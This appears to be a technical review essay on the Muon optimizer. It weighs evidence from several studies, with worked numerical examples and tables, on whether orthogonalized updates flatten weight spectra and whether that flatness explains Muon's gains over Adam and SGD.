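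Results on molecules were mixed. With an equivariant network, Muon had the lower average error on nine of twelve molecular properties, though several of those differences were smaller than the spread between seeds. With a simpler graph network, it roughly tied with Adam on one data set (0.704 against 0.702, where higher is better) and did worse on another, ZINC (an error of 0.181 against 0.169). The spectral measurements cover only the ModelNet40 networks. Measuring the ZINC weights would have been a useful test, because if Muon flattened them too, it would have produced flatter weights without better performance.

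### The best step size in each singular direction

Wang and colleagues explain Muon's advantage by what the weak directions contain. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Allocation*, instead measure how large a step the loss tolerates in each direction. They took checkpoints from a 64-million-parameter language model during Muon training and decomposed the momentum of its 72 weight matrices into singular components. Then they built one probe for each rank. The first probe moves every matrix along its strongest singular direction, the second moves every matrix along its second strongest, and so on. Along each probe they approximated the loss by a parabola:

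loss after a step of size η ≈ loss before − sη + ½cη²

Here s is the rate at which the loss starts to fall, and c is the curvature, which measures how quickly the fall turns into a rise. The parabola is lowest at η = s/c. Suppose s = 10 and c = 1,000 along one direction, and s = 1 and c = 20 along another. The best steps are 0.01 and 0.05, so the best step is larger along the direction with the weaker gradient.

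Wu and colleagues measured the loss on text that had not contributed to the latest momentum update. This matters most for the weakest directions, which appear to tolerate much larger steps when the loss is measured on the text that produced the gradient. Much of that apparent tolerance comes from fitting the same batch again.

The best step size for the strongest direction was close to the 0.0122 that Muon was already using. Across the weaker directions, it soon levelled off at several times that size. Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest direction limits the learning rate for all the others. The gap grew during training, and the best step size for the second direction went from about twice that for the first at training step 50 to about five times a few hundred steps later. The profile was similar in a 124-million-parameter model and in a model trained with AdamW.

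These profiles suggest why Muon beats Adam and Adam beats SGD on transformers. SGD's step in each singular direction of the momentum is proportional to the singular value, so it moves furthest in the direction that tolerates the least movement. Compared with SGD, Adam makes its steps in the weaker directions about ten times larger relative to the strongest, but the strongest still dominates. Muon takes equal steps in all these directions, which is closer to what the loss allows.

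This also implies that a flat update is not the best one. Wu and colleagues modified Muon to keep its usual step in the strongest direction and take larger steps elsewhere. The full version, SAMuon, needed 13.3–24.0% fewer training tokens than Muon to reach the same validation loss in models from 124 million to 1 billion parameters. A simpler version, SAMuon-lite, treats only the strongest direction differently and saved 13.3–22.1%.

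SAMuon-lite is hard to reconcile with the idea that flatness itself produces the gains. In one setting that Wu and colleagues plot, it multiplies the step in every direction but the strongest by five. At width 768, its update then has 767 equal singular values and one that is a fifth as large. Its stable rank and effective rank are both about 767, against 768 for Muon, so by standard measures the two updates are almost equally flat. Yet one of them trains the model noticeably faster. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the Newton-Schulz steps from five to ten made orthogonalization more accurate but did not improve the model.

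The probes test one rank at a time, while a real update moves all ranks at once. Wu and colleagues call their estimate of the total possible gain very optimistic because it assumes that the directions do not interact. Their results concern updates and the loss, so they support the claim that weak directions should get larger steps than Adam gives them, but they do not show that the trained weights need to be flat.

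### What the comparisons control for

Wang and colleagues chose the learning rates of their 160-million-parameter models from a grid of nine values between 0.0002 and 0.1, so the comparison between all-Muon and all-Adam training is reasonably fair. In the mixed runs they kept Muon's learning rate fixed across combinations. They suggest that tuning it for each one might close the small gap between full Muon and Muon on the value, output and feed-forward matrices. Tuning might also change the ranking of the other combinations, including the odd gated results. The grid for the 0.7-billion-parameter model had only four values, the largest being 0.002. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) cites benchmarks by Wen and colleagues in which the size of Muon's gains depended on model scale and on how the experimenters tuned the optimizers.

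Weight decay could affect both the loss and the spectrum. Wang and colleagues switched it off for both optimizers, which isolates the effect of the update rule but differs from how developers train large models. Liu and colleagues found that without decay, the weights of Muon-trained models kept growing. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about five times the compute-optimal amount. Muon without decay was ahead early on, but Muon with decay finished with a lower loss than either AdamW or Muon without decay.

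Without decay, the random starting weights also stay in the matrix in full. A random 768-by-768 matrix already has an effective rank of about 466, so training without decay favours high-rank weights under either optimizer. In the study of three-dimensional shapes, the grid search allowed a different weight decay for each optimizer. That is the right way to compare accuracy, but some of the difference in rank may come from the decay.

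Wang and colleagues' results hold across ten seeds, so they do not depend on one lucky random draw. They could still differ with larger or smaller starting weights, because an optimizer that moves the weights only slightly, relative to their starting size, leaves most of the random spectrum in place. A fair comparison of weight spectra would therefore also report how far each optimizer moved the weights from their starting values.

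Wang and colleagues compare the weights after equal numbers of training steps, when the Muon model has a much lower loss. Some of the difference in spectrum may therefore reflect how far each model has progressed. Comparing the models at the same loss would separate this from the effect of the optimizer.

Most of this evidence is also correlational, since changing the optimizer changes both the weight spectrum and the loss. The two effects do not always occur together. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, Muon preserved rank in both a small text model and a small image model but beat AdamW only on text. To find out whether flat weights cause the gain, an experiment has to separate the two, as Goyal and Ramkumar tried to do by orthogonalizing only some of the singular values.

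## The view that flat updates need not produce flat weights

Wang and colleagues argue that Muon's flat steps produce flat weights, and they measured flatter weights in their language models. That measurement doesn't prove their argument, because orthogonalization controls each step but not the sum of the steps. Researchers have found several ways flat steps can add up to a matrix with uneven singular values, mostly in networks simple enough to solve exactly. Numerical examples in this section are illustrations unless credited to an experiment.

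### Directions that stop growing at different times

In the two-mode network, idealized Muon grows each factor at constant speed until its mode reaches the target. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) also derive this result in *From Parallel to Sequential*. With targets of 10 and 1, the factors' singular values stop at the square roots, about 3.16 and 1, so each factor has a stable rank of 1.1 out of a possible 2.

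*Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) shows that Muon and gradient descent, started from almost zero, reach the same final spectrum. Both arrive at the balanced solution, in which the two factors have the same singular values as each other. In this setting the data determine the final spectrum, and the optimizer affects only how training reaches it.

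In *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the weights start aligned with the target. They study LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a pretrained matrix and trains a low-rank addition AB to it. They prove that if the weights start small, the singular values of AB grow at nearly the same rate, even though the optimizer orthogonalizes the updates of A and B separately. In a simulation, they fitted AB to a rank-5 target with singular values 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7, using Muon with a learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum. The five singular values rose together, and the smallest reached its target first.

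The table applies the idealized growth law to their target. It ignores the small random start, so the step counts are approximate.

| Step | Singular values of AB | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 122 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.7 | 4.2 |
| 173 | 3, 3, 3, 1.5, 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 224 | 5, 5, 3, 1.5, 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 283 | 8, 5, 3, 1.5, 0.7 | 1.6 |

Someone who measured the matrix at step 84 would conclude that Muon produces perfectly flat weights, but by step 283 one direction dominates the matrix.

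Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models with rank-8 adapters, RoBERTa-Base on sentiment classification and a 1-billion-parameter Llama on instruction following. Under Muon, the adapters' singular values rose almost in parallel throughout training, and their effective rank (on plain singular values) stayed close to 8. This pattern was less consistent under AdamW. The theory predicts parallel growth to the end if training stops before any direction reaches its target. The adapter is also only the change to the matrix, and the frozen pretrained part keeps its original spectrum.

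### Steps that add up and steps that cancel

Suppose Muon takes 10,000 steps, each with all singular values equal to 0.001. If every step pushes along the same pair of singular directions with the same sign, the steps sum to a matrix with a singular value of 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 in that direction. If the steps are instead independent random orthogonal matrices, they mostly cancel, and at large width their sum has a spectral norm of about 2 × √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.2. This sum is not flat either, because it resembles a random Gaussian matrix, with singular values spread between 0 and 0.2.

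A single run can combine consistent and random updates. In a 768-by-768 matrix, for example, one direction could receive the same push at every step while the other 767 rotate at random. Each update is orthogonal and has the maximum stable rank, 768. The sum of the updates has one singular value of 10 and the rest below 0.2, so its stable rank is about 1.08.

Momentum makes consecutive steps similar, so random steps cancel less than this example suggests. If each random orthogonal matrix were repeated for 20 consecutive steps, the bulk would reach about 0.9 instead of 0.2, still far below 10.

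The directions that persist are likely to be the ones with strong gradients. Suppose that noise adds a small random matrix Ξ to a square gradient with singular values σᵢ. In the gradient's own singular directions, entry (i, j) of the orthogonalized step then changes by

(Ξᵢⱼ − Ξⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ)

For two directions with singular values of 10, the denominator is 20. For two with singular values of 0.1, it is 0.2, so the same noise disturbs their part of the step 100 times as much. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* uses this formula to estimate the batch size at which noise and signal contribute equally to a Muon step. The formula holds only while the noise is small compared with the singular values. Within that range, it suggests that weak directions turn more from step to step than strong ones, and so cancel more.

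*From Muon to Spectra*, an unfinished blog derivation, conjectures that noise under Muon pushes singular values apart most strongly when they are close together, which would stop a spectrum from becoming flat. The derivation divides by σᵢ − σⱼ, which is correct for the singular vectors taken separately. In the product UVᵀ, however, the divergent parts cancel and leave σᵢ + σⱼ in the denominator, so close singular values do not amplify the noise. The post's table of experimental results is still blank.

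Jacobs and Burkholz work out how noise changes the order of learning. In their model, the weights share singular directions with the target, and each mode moves up or down by a fixed amount depending on the sign of its remaining error plus noise. If the errors are 10 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the strong mode moves the right way in 84% of steps and the weak one in 54%. At these rates, after 100 steps the strong mode has made a net 68 steps of progress and the weak one only 8, although every step was flat. When the noise is large, the average step becomes proportional to the error, as in gradient descent.

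They tested this by fitting a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 5. Muon learned the five directions together when each step used all 2,000 data points, but one after another, strongest first, when each step used a single point. Adding momentum did not change the pattern. Their two-layer theory predicts a weaker separation than this experiment showed. They suspect this is because their noise model has equal strength in every direction, while real batch noise has low rank.

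Changing the order of learning can change the final spectrum when many solutions fit the data, but not when the data determine the solution. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a diagonal linear network of depth 20 to recover 100 coefficients, only five of them non-zero, from 40 examples. For a diagonal matrix, Muon reduces to taking the sign of each gradient entry, and the singular values are the absolute values of the diagonal entries. With full-batch training, the network fitted the training data but spread its weight over many coefficients. With one example per step, or with artificial noise, it recovered the five correct ones. At depth 2, noise brought the solution closer to the correct one without recovering it exactly.

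Their evidence from larger networks is weaker. They trained a 162-million-parameter Llama model on 3.2 billion tokens with Muon at three batch sizes. They then computed the effective rank of each linear layer from its plain singular values and summed the ranks.

| Batch size | Summed effective rank, fixed learning rate | Summed effective rank, learning rate scaled with batch |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 42,928 |
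| 512 | 43,040 | 42,952 |
| 1,024 | 43,182 | 43,048 |

Effective rank rose with batch size, as predicted, and the differences between the smallest and largest batches exceeded the confidence intervals over three seeds. But the total rise was only 0.6% with a fixed learning rate and 0.3% with a scaled one. In a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices rose by roughly 42% over the range of batch sizes, although the two largest batches had one seed each.

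Another possible explanation is the number of steps. With a fixed amount of data, the language model trains for about 24,400 steps at a batch size of 256 and 6,104 at a batch size of 1,024. The small-batch run therefore has more steps in which to move away from its random starting weights, which already have a high effective rank. Scaling the learning rate with the batch size only partly compensates for this.

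### Weak momentum, starting weights and weight decay

A Muon step is also not perfectly flat, because Newton-Schulz iteration leaves very small singular values well below 1. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* quantifies this for the polynomial 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵. After five applications, any normalized momentum singular value below about 0.003 comes out at 0.1 or less. A direction updated at 0.1 or less on every one of the 10,000 steps would reach a singular value of at most 1, compared with 10 for a direction updated at 1.

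The threshold depends on the polynomial. Jordan and colleagues' coefficients raise an input of 0.003 to about 1.1, and the output falls to 0.1 only for inputs near 0.0002. With their recipe, incomplete orthogonalization should have little effect on the weights of small models, but it could matter more in the last layers of very large ones.

The starting weights also affect how flat the final spectrum is, because equal growth in the singular values flattens a matrix only if the growth is large compared with the starting values. A 768-by-768 matrix with Gaussian entries of standard deviation 0.02 has singular values between about 0 and 1.1. If Muon raised each of them by 0.5, the spectrum would run from 0.5 to 1.6, with the largest value more than three times the smallest, whereas raising each by 10 would give a nearly flat spectrum from 10 to 11.1.

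When two factors start with unequal singular values, their final values also depend on the optimizer. Rhee and colleagues show that once the weights align with each other and the target, Muon preserves the difference between the two factors' singular values, whereas gradient descent preserves the difference between their squares. For a mode with target 10 whose factors start at 1 and almost 0, Muon ends at 3.70 and 2.70, and gradient descent ends at 3.24 and 3.08. Both pairs multiply to 10, so the network computes the same function with different weight spectra.

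Weight decay changes the shape of the spectrum only in combination with steps that persist to different degrees. Let m be the average push a direction receives per step, with m = 1 if every step pushes the same way and m = 0.1 if 55% push up and 45% push down. Assuming fixed singular directions, each step turns σ into

(1 − ηλ)σ + ηm

A singular value settles at σ = m/λ, where m measures how consistently the steps push in that direction. With the learning rate η and weight decay λ both at 0.01, a direction with m = 1 settles at the ceiling of 100 and one with m = 0.1 settles at 10. Directions that only rotate at random stay below about √(2η/λ) = 1.4. In a run much longer than 1/(ηλ) = 10,000 steps, the weight spectrum therefore comes to reflect these differences in consistency.

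### A condition for flattening

*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* gives an explicit condition for when a matrix becomes flatter or less flat. Pierfrancesco Beneventano, Mahmoud Abdelmoneum and Tomaso Poggio of MIT published the paper and state that an AI system wrote all of it except one section, in which they describe how they produced it. They gave the system a research question and sent it reviews of its drafts over five main rounds. They also report inspecting the theorem statements, proof dependencies and experimental logs by hand, and they ask other researchers to look for errors.

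They study a regression problem, XW = Y, in which the matrix X holds fewer examples than inputs, so many weight matrices W fit the data perfectly. W can change freely in any direction that X does not detect. Let P⊥ be the projection onto those undetected directions. Once the data fit, the gradient is zero, but momentum keeps the real optimizer moving. They model this motion as a step of −ηUVᵀ, built from the singular vectors of the weights themselves, followed by a projection back onto the set of perfect solutions:

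dW/dt = −η P⊥UVᵀ

The growth rule then gives each singular value a simple equation:

dσᵢ/dt = −ηαᵢ, with αᵢ = ‖P⊥uᵢ‖²

Here uᵢ is an input direction of the model, because inputs are the rows of X. The number αᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of that direction the data leave free. The singular value stays the same if the data fix the direction completely, and shrinks at the full rate η if they leave it completely free.

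Whether the spectrum flattens depends on which directions are free. Beneventano and colleagues divide the singular values by the Frobenius norm, writing the results as sᵢ, and measure unevenness by

R = −Σ log(sᵢ + sⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

At a fixed Frobenius norm, R is lowest when all r singular values are equal. They prove that R falls or stays constant exactly when

α₁q₁ + … + αᵣqᵣ ≤ 0, with qᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ 1/(sᵢ + sⱼ) − ½r(r − 1)sᵢ

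The weight qᵢ is smallest for the strongest direction and largest for the weakest. The spectrum flattens when the data let the strong directions shrink but keep the weak ones from shrinking. The table starts from singular values 3, 1 and 1 (stable rank 1.22) and reduces each by 0.5 times its α.

| α for the three directions | Singular values afterwards | Stable rank | Effect on the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
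| 1, 0, 0 | 2.5, 1, 1 | 1.32 | flatter |
| 1, ⅓, ⅓ | 2.5, 0.83, 0.83 | 1.22 | same shape |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.08 | less flat |

In Beneventano and colleagues' counterexample, three α values are equal and a perfectly flat step leaves the matrix less flat. Setting every α to 1 is degenerate because the data then require every output to be zero, but setting every α to ½ also makes the matrix less flat and allows non-zero targets.

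### The strong assumptions

The model describes only weights that are shrinking. If W grows from small values towards a target, its gradient points in the opposite direction to W, so the Muon step adds equal amounts to the singular values instead of subtracting from them, which flattens an uneven spectrum. The condition therefore applies after the network has fitted its data, not during the phase when most learning happens. Large language models usually don't reach that later phase.

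The flow also uses the singular vectors of the weights where real Muon uses those of the momentum. The two agree only if the momentum and the weights share singular vectors and the step shrinks the weights. Beneventano and colleagues prove that if the mismatch is small, the error stays small for a limited time. But the mismatch was large in the language models that Goyal and Ramkumar measured, where nearly all of each update lay outside the weights' singular pairs.

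The theorem requires all singular values to be different, so it can describe weights approaching a flat spectrum but not reaching one. As two singular values get closer, the largest step size for which the theory holds shrinks to zero. The abstract also states that the flat step increases spectral entropy the most among updates that do not depend on the current weight spectrum, but this result is not in any of the paper's four theorems.

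### Matrix-sensing tests

Beneventano and colleagues tested their account on matrix sensing, the task of recovering a matrix from a few random linear measurements of its entries. They compared Muon's solution with the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which gradient descent is known to find when it starts near zero. That solution tends to concentrate on a few singular values.

Over ten small random problems, the nuclear norm of Muon's solution was 1.29 to 2.02 times the minimum, with a mean of 1.59. In one larger problem, it was 20.3, and the minimum was 14.1. Muon's singular values were flatter in every small problem, with a spectral entropy about 1.08 higher on average. If Muon favored low-rank solutions, as some arguments from the spectral norm suggest, its nuclear norms should have been closer to the minimum.

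These results show that flat steps can favour flat solutions when many solutions fit. The comparison is easy to pass, though, because the minimum-nuclear-norm solution is one of the least flat available. Beneventano and colleagues call the tests sanity checks because they use general measurements, which add terms linking different directions to the singular-value equation. The sum that decides flattening was negative on average early in training, as the theory requires. Later it fluctuated around zero, with a magnitude of about one millionth.

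Some of the supporting evidence is missing. The abstract states that gradient descent with steps of the same norm as Muon's does not reproduce the effect, but the experimental sections report no results for that comparison. The text gives values for the mismatch between the orthogonal factors of the momentum and the weights, but the figure meant to show them is an empty placeholder. The weight decay rules, as printed, are also confusing, because the "coupled" and "decoupled" versions both shrink the weights directly and differ mainly in how strongly. The reported contrast between them is therefore not a comparison of coupled and decoupled decay.

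### Transformer tests

Beneventano and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter NanoGPT model on web text for 5,000 steps with Muon and with AdamW. Muon's attention matrices had higher spectral entropy at every checkpoint, by 0.38 on average. For the attention input projection, effective rank was 58.0 under Muon and 22.2 under AdamW. Effective rank here is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares, not the entropy version. Its maximum for a matrix of this width is 768.

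By this measure, the Muon matrix is flatter than the AdamW one but far from flat, since a random matrix of this size would score above 550. In this reported case, flat updates added up to a concentrated matrix.

However, either the run used a scale factor larger than one, such as Moonshot's, or one of the printed numbers is wrong. Dividing the reported nuclear norm, 655.7, by the effective rank shows that the largest singular value is at least 11.3. With a scale factor of one and the reported learning rate of 0.0006, 5,000 steps could add at most about 3 to that value, and ordinary starting weights would add less than 2. The experiment also used a single seed and gave both optimizers the same learning rate, although a given learning rate has a different effect in each.

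Beneventano and colleagues separately trained a small NanoGPT on Shakespeare and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with three seeds per optimizer. Muon preserved stable rank on both tasks. It beat AdamW only on text, which was also the only task where AdamW lost stable rank. The group concludes that flat steps help when many directions must stay active, and can hurt when a few directions suffice or the spectrum is already well spread.

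The paper describes this reversal as directional evidence. The two tasks differ in data, size, objective and input type, and the paper gives no architecture or training settings for the vision model. Muon kept its stable rank in both cases, so the result is not an example of flat updates producing uneven weights.

### Why measured weights still come out flatter

Defenders of the flattening view can point out that language-model weights came out flatter under Muon than under Adam in the models that Wang and colleagues and others measured. This is consistent with the view described here, which is only that flat updates need not produce flat weights, even if they often do.

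Goyal and Ramkumar attribute the pattern to a restraint on the largest singular values, which is also a reason to expect it. Early in training, when few directions have reached their targets, equal growth visibly flattens the spectrum.

The mechanisms in this section predict when the pattern should weaken. Under idealized Muon, weights should become less flat as training continues and more directions reach their targets. They should also be less flat when small batches make updates along the weak directions flip sign. With weight decay, singular values should grow larger than the rest in directions that receive a consistent push. Comparing Muon and AdamW at one checkpoint, with one batch size and one decay setting, cannot test these predictions. Tracking the weight spectrum over a long run would test them, particularly if one also records how often successive steps push each singular direction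 the same way.

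## The view that a flat spectrum is a by-product, not the cause of Muon's gains

Muon-trained weights often have flatter spectra than Adam-trained ones, but this flatness need not be the reason Muon trains faster. Orthogonalizing the momentum enlarges its weak directions and keeps the strong ones from dominating the step. Either effect might improve the model, flatten the weights, or do both. Goyal and Ramkumar tried to separate the two effects by orthogonalizing only part of the momentum's spectrum. They conclude that restraining the strong directions keeps the weights flat, while enlarging the weak ones lowers the loss.

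### Orthogonalizing part of the spectrum

Spectrally Targeted Muon splits the singular values of the momentum matrix M at a threshold τ. To avoid an SVD, it uses the matrix MᵀM − τ²I, whose eigenvalues σ² − τ² are positive when the singular value σ is above τ and negative when it is below. Newton-Schulz iteration turns these eigenvalues into +1 and −1, which gives a matrix S. The matrix ½(I + S) then keeps only the input directions above τ, and ½(I − S) keeps only those below. One version of the optimizer orthogonalizes the part above τ and adds the rest of the momentum unchanged, and the other orthogonalizes the part below τ.

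Suppose the momentum has singular values 0.02, 0.002 and 0.0002, and the threshold τ is 0.003. Muon would turn all three into 1. Orthogonalizing only the directions above the threshold gives 1, 0.002 and 0.0002, so only one direction really trains. Orthogonalizing only those below it gives 0.02, 1 and 1, so the strongest direction gets a fiftieth of the step the others get. Every momentum singular value in the language model was far below one, so orthogonalizing a direction always enlarged its singular value.

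Goyal and Ramkumar trained a 12-layer transformer of width 768 for 1,530 steps on 0.8 billion tokens of web text. All the Muon variants used a learning rate of 0.05. The table shows the final validation loss, averaged over three seeds.

| Threshold τ | Orthogonalizing above τ | Orthogonalizing below τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 3.875 | 3.309 |
| 0.001 | 3.714 | 3.409 |
| 0.0004 | 3.573 | 3.633 |
| 0.0002 | 3.486 | 3.739 |
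| 0.0001 | 3.425 | 3.772 |

Full Muon reached 3.280 and AdamW with warmup 3.396. Normalized SGD, which divides the whole momentum matrix by its spectral norm, reached 3.591.

Orthogonalizing all but the few strongest directions reached a loss within 0.03 of Muon's, although the orthogonalized part held at most 13% of the momentum's squared Frobenius norm. Orthogonalizing only the strong directions always did worse than AdamW, even when they held 96% of the squared norm, and did worse than normalized SGD at the two highest thresholds. A larger learning rate did not help. At τ = 0.0001, raising it from 0.05 to 0.095 increased the loss from 3.425 to 3.521.

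The threshold τ is an absolute number, but the scale of the momentum differs from matrix to matrix. A matrix whose singular values all lie below τ receives only its raw momentum and practically stops training. This happened to most of the deeper layers in the runs that orthogonalized above a high threshold, which partly explains their poor losses. In the runs that orthogonalized below a low threshold, the feed-forward output matrices barely trained, and a hard batch near step 1,020 caused loss spikes. The 3.309 result is more trustworthy because that optimizer orthogonalized nearly every direction.

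The normalized SGD baseline was also flawed, because its estimate of the spectral norm failed in about 5–10% of cases and produced oversized steps. Goyal and Ramkumar expect a correct version to do at least as well as 3.591.

### Weight rank and loss in the language model

The effective rank of the weights stayed high under Muon and fell a lot under AdamW. It fell most in the runs that orthogonalized only the strong directions of the update, and in those runs the attention output matrices, which started at zero, never gained much rank. Goyal and Ramkumar attribute this to the strong directions, which tend to line up with singular directions that the weights already have. An update dominated by them keeps strengthening the directions that are already strong in the weights.

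They give two reasons for thinking that flatness does not determine the loss. AdamW loses rank and still performs well, and the runs that orthogonalized below the threshold kept Muon's rank without matching its loss. They describe a flat weight spectrum as "cheap" because any update that uses the full spectrum preserves it.

The AdamW comparison is weak evidence for the by-product view. AdamW had a lower weight rank and a higher loss than Muon, and warmup raised AdamW's rank and lowered its loss. The runs that orthogonalized only the strong directions had the lowest rank and a higher loss than AdamW with warmup. These results fit the idea that flatter weights go with better models. The exceptions are the runs that orthogonalized below the threshold, but the cleanest of those had a loss only 0.03 higher than Muon's, and the larger gaps came from runs in which some matrices barely trained.

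The component ablation by Wang and colleagues supports this view better, because Muon flattened the spectra of the query and key matrices but barely lowered the loss.

### The reversal on CIFAR-10

Goyal and Ramkumar ran the same test on a six-layer image classifier, with 20 runs per setting, and the pattern reversed. Orthogonalizing the strong directions with a threshold of 1 or lower matched full Muon, at about 93.5% accuracy. Thresholds of 5 and 10 lowered accuracy, and plain SGD with momentum did worse still. Orthogonalizing only the directions below the threshold did about as badly as SGD, and got worse as the threshold rose.

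The cause is the scale of the momentum. In the image classifier, the singular values that mattered were mostly above one, so setting them to one shrank them. With τ = 10, orthogonalizing below the threshold lowers a singular value of 8 to 1 but leaves one of 40 at 40, so the strongest direction dominates even more. In both networks, the successful version stopped the strongest directions from dominating the update, by shrinking them in the image classifier and by enlarging everything else in the language model.

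Multiplying an entire update by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 100. If the learning rate can be tuned, enlarging the weak directions and shrinking the strong ones therefore amount to the same change in their relative size. Goyal and Ramkumar kept the learning rate fixed across variants, apart from a few single-seed checks. This makes it harder to say that the loss falls because weak directions are enlarged rather than because strong ones are restrained.

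The image classifier is the clearest case of a flat spectrum without Muon's full gain. At high thresholds, accuracy fell towards SGD's, but the final weight matrices still had much lower condition numbers than those trained with SGD. The experiment used the same learning rate for every optimizer, so poor tuning may explain part of the lost accuracy.

### Random and inverted update spectra

If Muon's gains depended on a precisely flat update, scrambling its singular values should hurt. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Not That Special*, tried this with an optimizer they call Kaon. It keeps the gradient's singular directions and replaces its singular values with noise. To do this cheaply, Kaon repeatedly applies the map

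x → 4.1x(1 − x²)²

to every singular value, using only matrix multiplications. The map is chaotic, so nearby inputs soon separate. Starting values of 0.010 and 0.011 become 0.15 and 0.64 after five rounds.

Kaon closely matched Muon in language-model training across three seeds and a range of learning rates. This is strong evidence against any explanation that requires all the update's singular values to be equal. It is weaker evidence against the view that weak directions matter, because a random spectrum is still broad. If 768 singular values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, their effective rank is about 630, computed from the unsquared values. The noise also depends little on how strong each direction was in the gradient, so weak and strong directions get similar steps on average.

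Shumaylov and colleagues also built Freon, a family of optimizers that raises each singular value to a power p. SGD corresponds to p = 1 and Muon to p = 0. Their best settings had p between 0 and −1 (c between ½ and 1 in their notation, where p = 1 − 2c). A negative power inverts the spectrum, so the weakest direction of the gradient gets the largest step. Freon with p = −⅓ closely matched Muon. In Goyal and Ramkumar's 3.309 run, the strongest directions also got the smallest steps.

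Inverted updates are a problem for the steepest-descent argument for Muon. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that if a norm depends only on a matrix's singular values, the steepest step under that norm never reverses the order of the gradient's singular values. Inverted updates are therefore not steepest descent under any such norm, yet they train language models about as well as Muon does.

They also tested whether SGD fails only because its largest singular values are too large. Their truncated SGD sets a fixed percentage of the largest values to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With the learning rate varied for each method, it did better than SGD but worse than Muon. Removing the strongest directions is therefore not enough to match Muon, and the differences among the remaining directions also have to shrink.

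### Partly flattened updates

A power between 0 and 1 flattens the update only partly. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, compared p = 1, ½, ¼ and 0 in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, tuning the matrices' learning rate separately for each power. When applied to ordinary momentum, p = 0 (Muon) was the most stable across learning rates, but p = ¼ did better once training was stable.

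Qi and colleagues also applied these powers to Adam's update, in which each entry has already been divided by its typical size. Setting p = ½ helped slightly, but full orthogonalization made the results worse. Muon showed no significant advantage over well-tuned Adam. They used no weight decay and none of the techniques that limit attention scores, and they think such choices explain why their result differs from earlier reports.

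Dong and Sawin (2026), in *Muon^p*, reached a different result for pretraining. They mostly used p = ⅓, which they compute by repeating x → x + c(y − x³), where y is the original singular value and c a constant. This converges to x = y^⅓. The p = ⅓ update did worse than Muon even when they computed both with an exact SVD, so approximation error was not the reason. The weights also lost effective rank much faster than under Muon. Dong and Sawin accept Wang and colleagues' explanation of why equal steps help in pretraining.

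Fine-tuning gave the opposite result. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with p = ⅓ solved 48.3% of grade-school maths problems in at least one of eight attempts, against 46.4% with AdamW and 41.8% with Muon. Muon also came last when the starting model had been pretrained with Muon, so a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers does not explain its weakness. Dong and Sawin suggest that a pretrained model needs changes in only a few directions, which the gradient's singular values help to identify.

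The table compares the powers. The third column gives the step in a direction whose gradient is 100 times weaker than the strongest, relative to the step in the strongest direction.

| Power p | Tested by | Relative step in the weak direction | Pretraining result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (SGD) | Qi and colleagues | 0.01 | much less stable than Muon |
| ½ | Qi and colleagues | 0.1 | more stable than SGD, less than Muon |
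| ⅓ | Dong and Sawin | 0.22 | worse than Muon |
| ¼ | Qi and colleagues | 0.32 | better than Muon once stable |
| 0 (Muon) | all | 1 | reference |
| −⅓ | Shumaylov and colleagues | 4.6 | close to Muon |
| random | Shumaylov and colleagues | random | close to Muon |

Qi and colleagues suspect that weak directions contain mostly noise late in training and that Muon amplifies it, but Goyal and Ramkumar conclude that weak directions are not noise. The length of training may explain the disagreement. Both groups used batches of about half a million tokens, but Qi and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps and Goyal and Ramkumar for 1,530. Dong and Sawin found that switching from Muon to p = ⅓ for the last 500 steps of pretraining lowered the loss more than cutting the learning rate did. This also suggests that full-sized steps in weak directions become less useful towards the end of training.

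Shumaylov and colleagues' results instead point towards even larger steps in the weak directions. They measured the change in loss for many combinations of power and learning rate at several points in GPT-2 training. On the batch that produced the gradient, p = −1 lowered the loss most. On the full validation set, the best power was mostly between 0 and −1 but varied considerably from batch to batch, so no single power seems to be best throughout training.

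### Larger stable learning rates

Muon's advantage might come from being able to take larger steps before training becomes unstable. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* derives a limit on the learning rate from the curvature of the loss. If the curvature is at most λ in every direction, a gradient step with a learning rate below 2/λ always lowers the loss. For Muon, the limit is 2/λ times the average singular value of the gradient.

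Suppose a gradient has singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, which average 3.25. At the limit, SGD moves the strong direction by 20/λ and each weak one by 2/λ, while Muon moves all four by 6.5/λ, more than three times as far as SGD moves the weak ones.

Muon's total step is shorter, though, with a Frobenius norm of 13/λ against 20.3/λ for SGD, and under this bound it can never be longer. The argument therefore shows that Muon redistributes movement between directions. Redistribution helps only if the weak directions tolerate more movement than the strong ones, and a bound with a single λ for all directions cannot show that.

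The supporting experiment used an image classifier without batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations and can hide instability. It tested four learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.01. At the higher rates, SGD diverged within a few steps while Muon kept lowering the loss. The two optimizers' learning rates are not directly comparable, and the test did not include Adam. But Qi and colleagues saw the same contrast between Muon and SGD in a language model, so the difference in stability is probably real.

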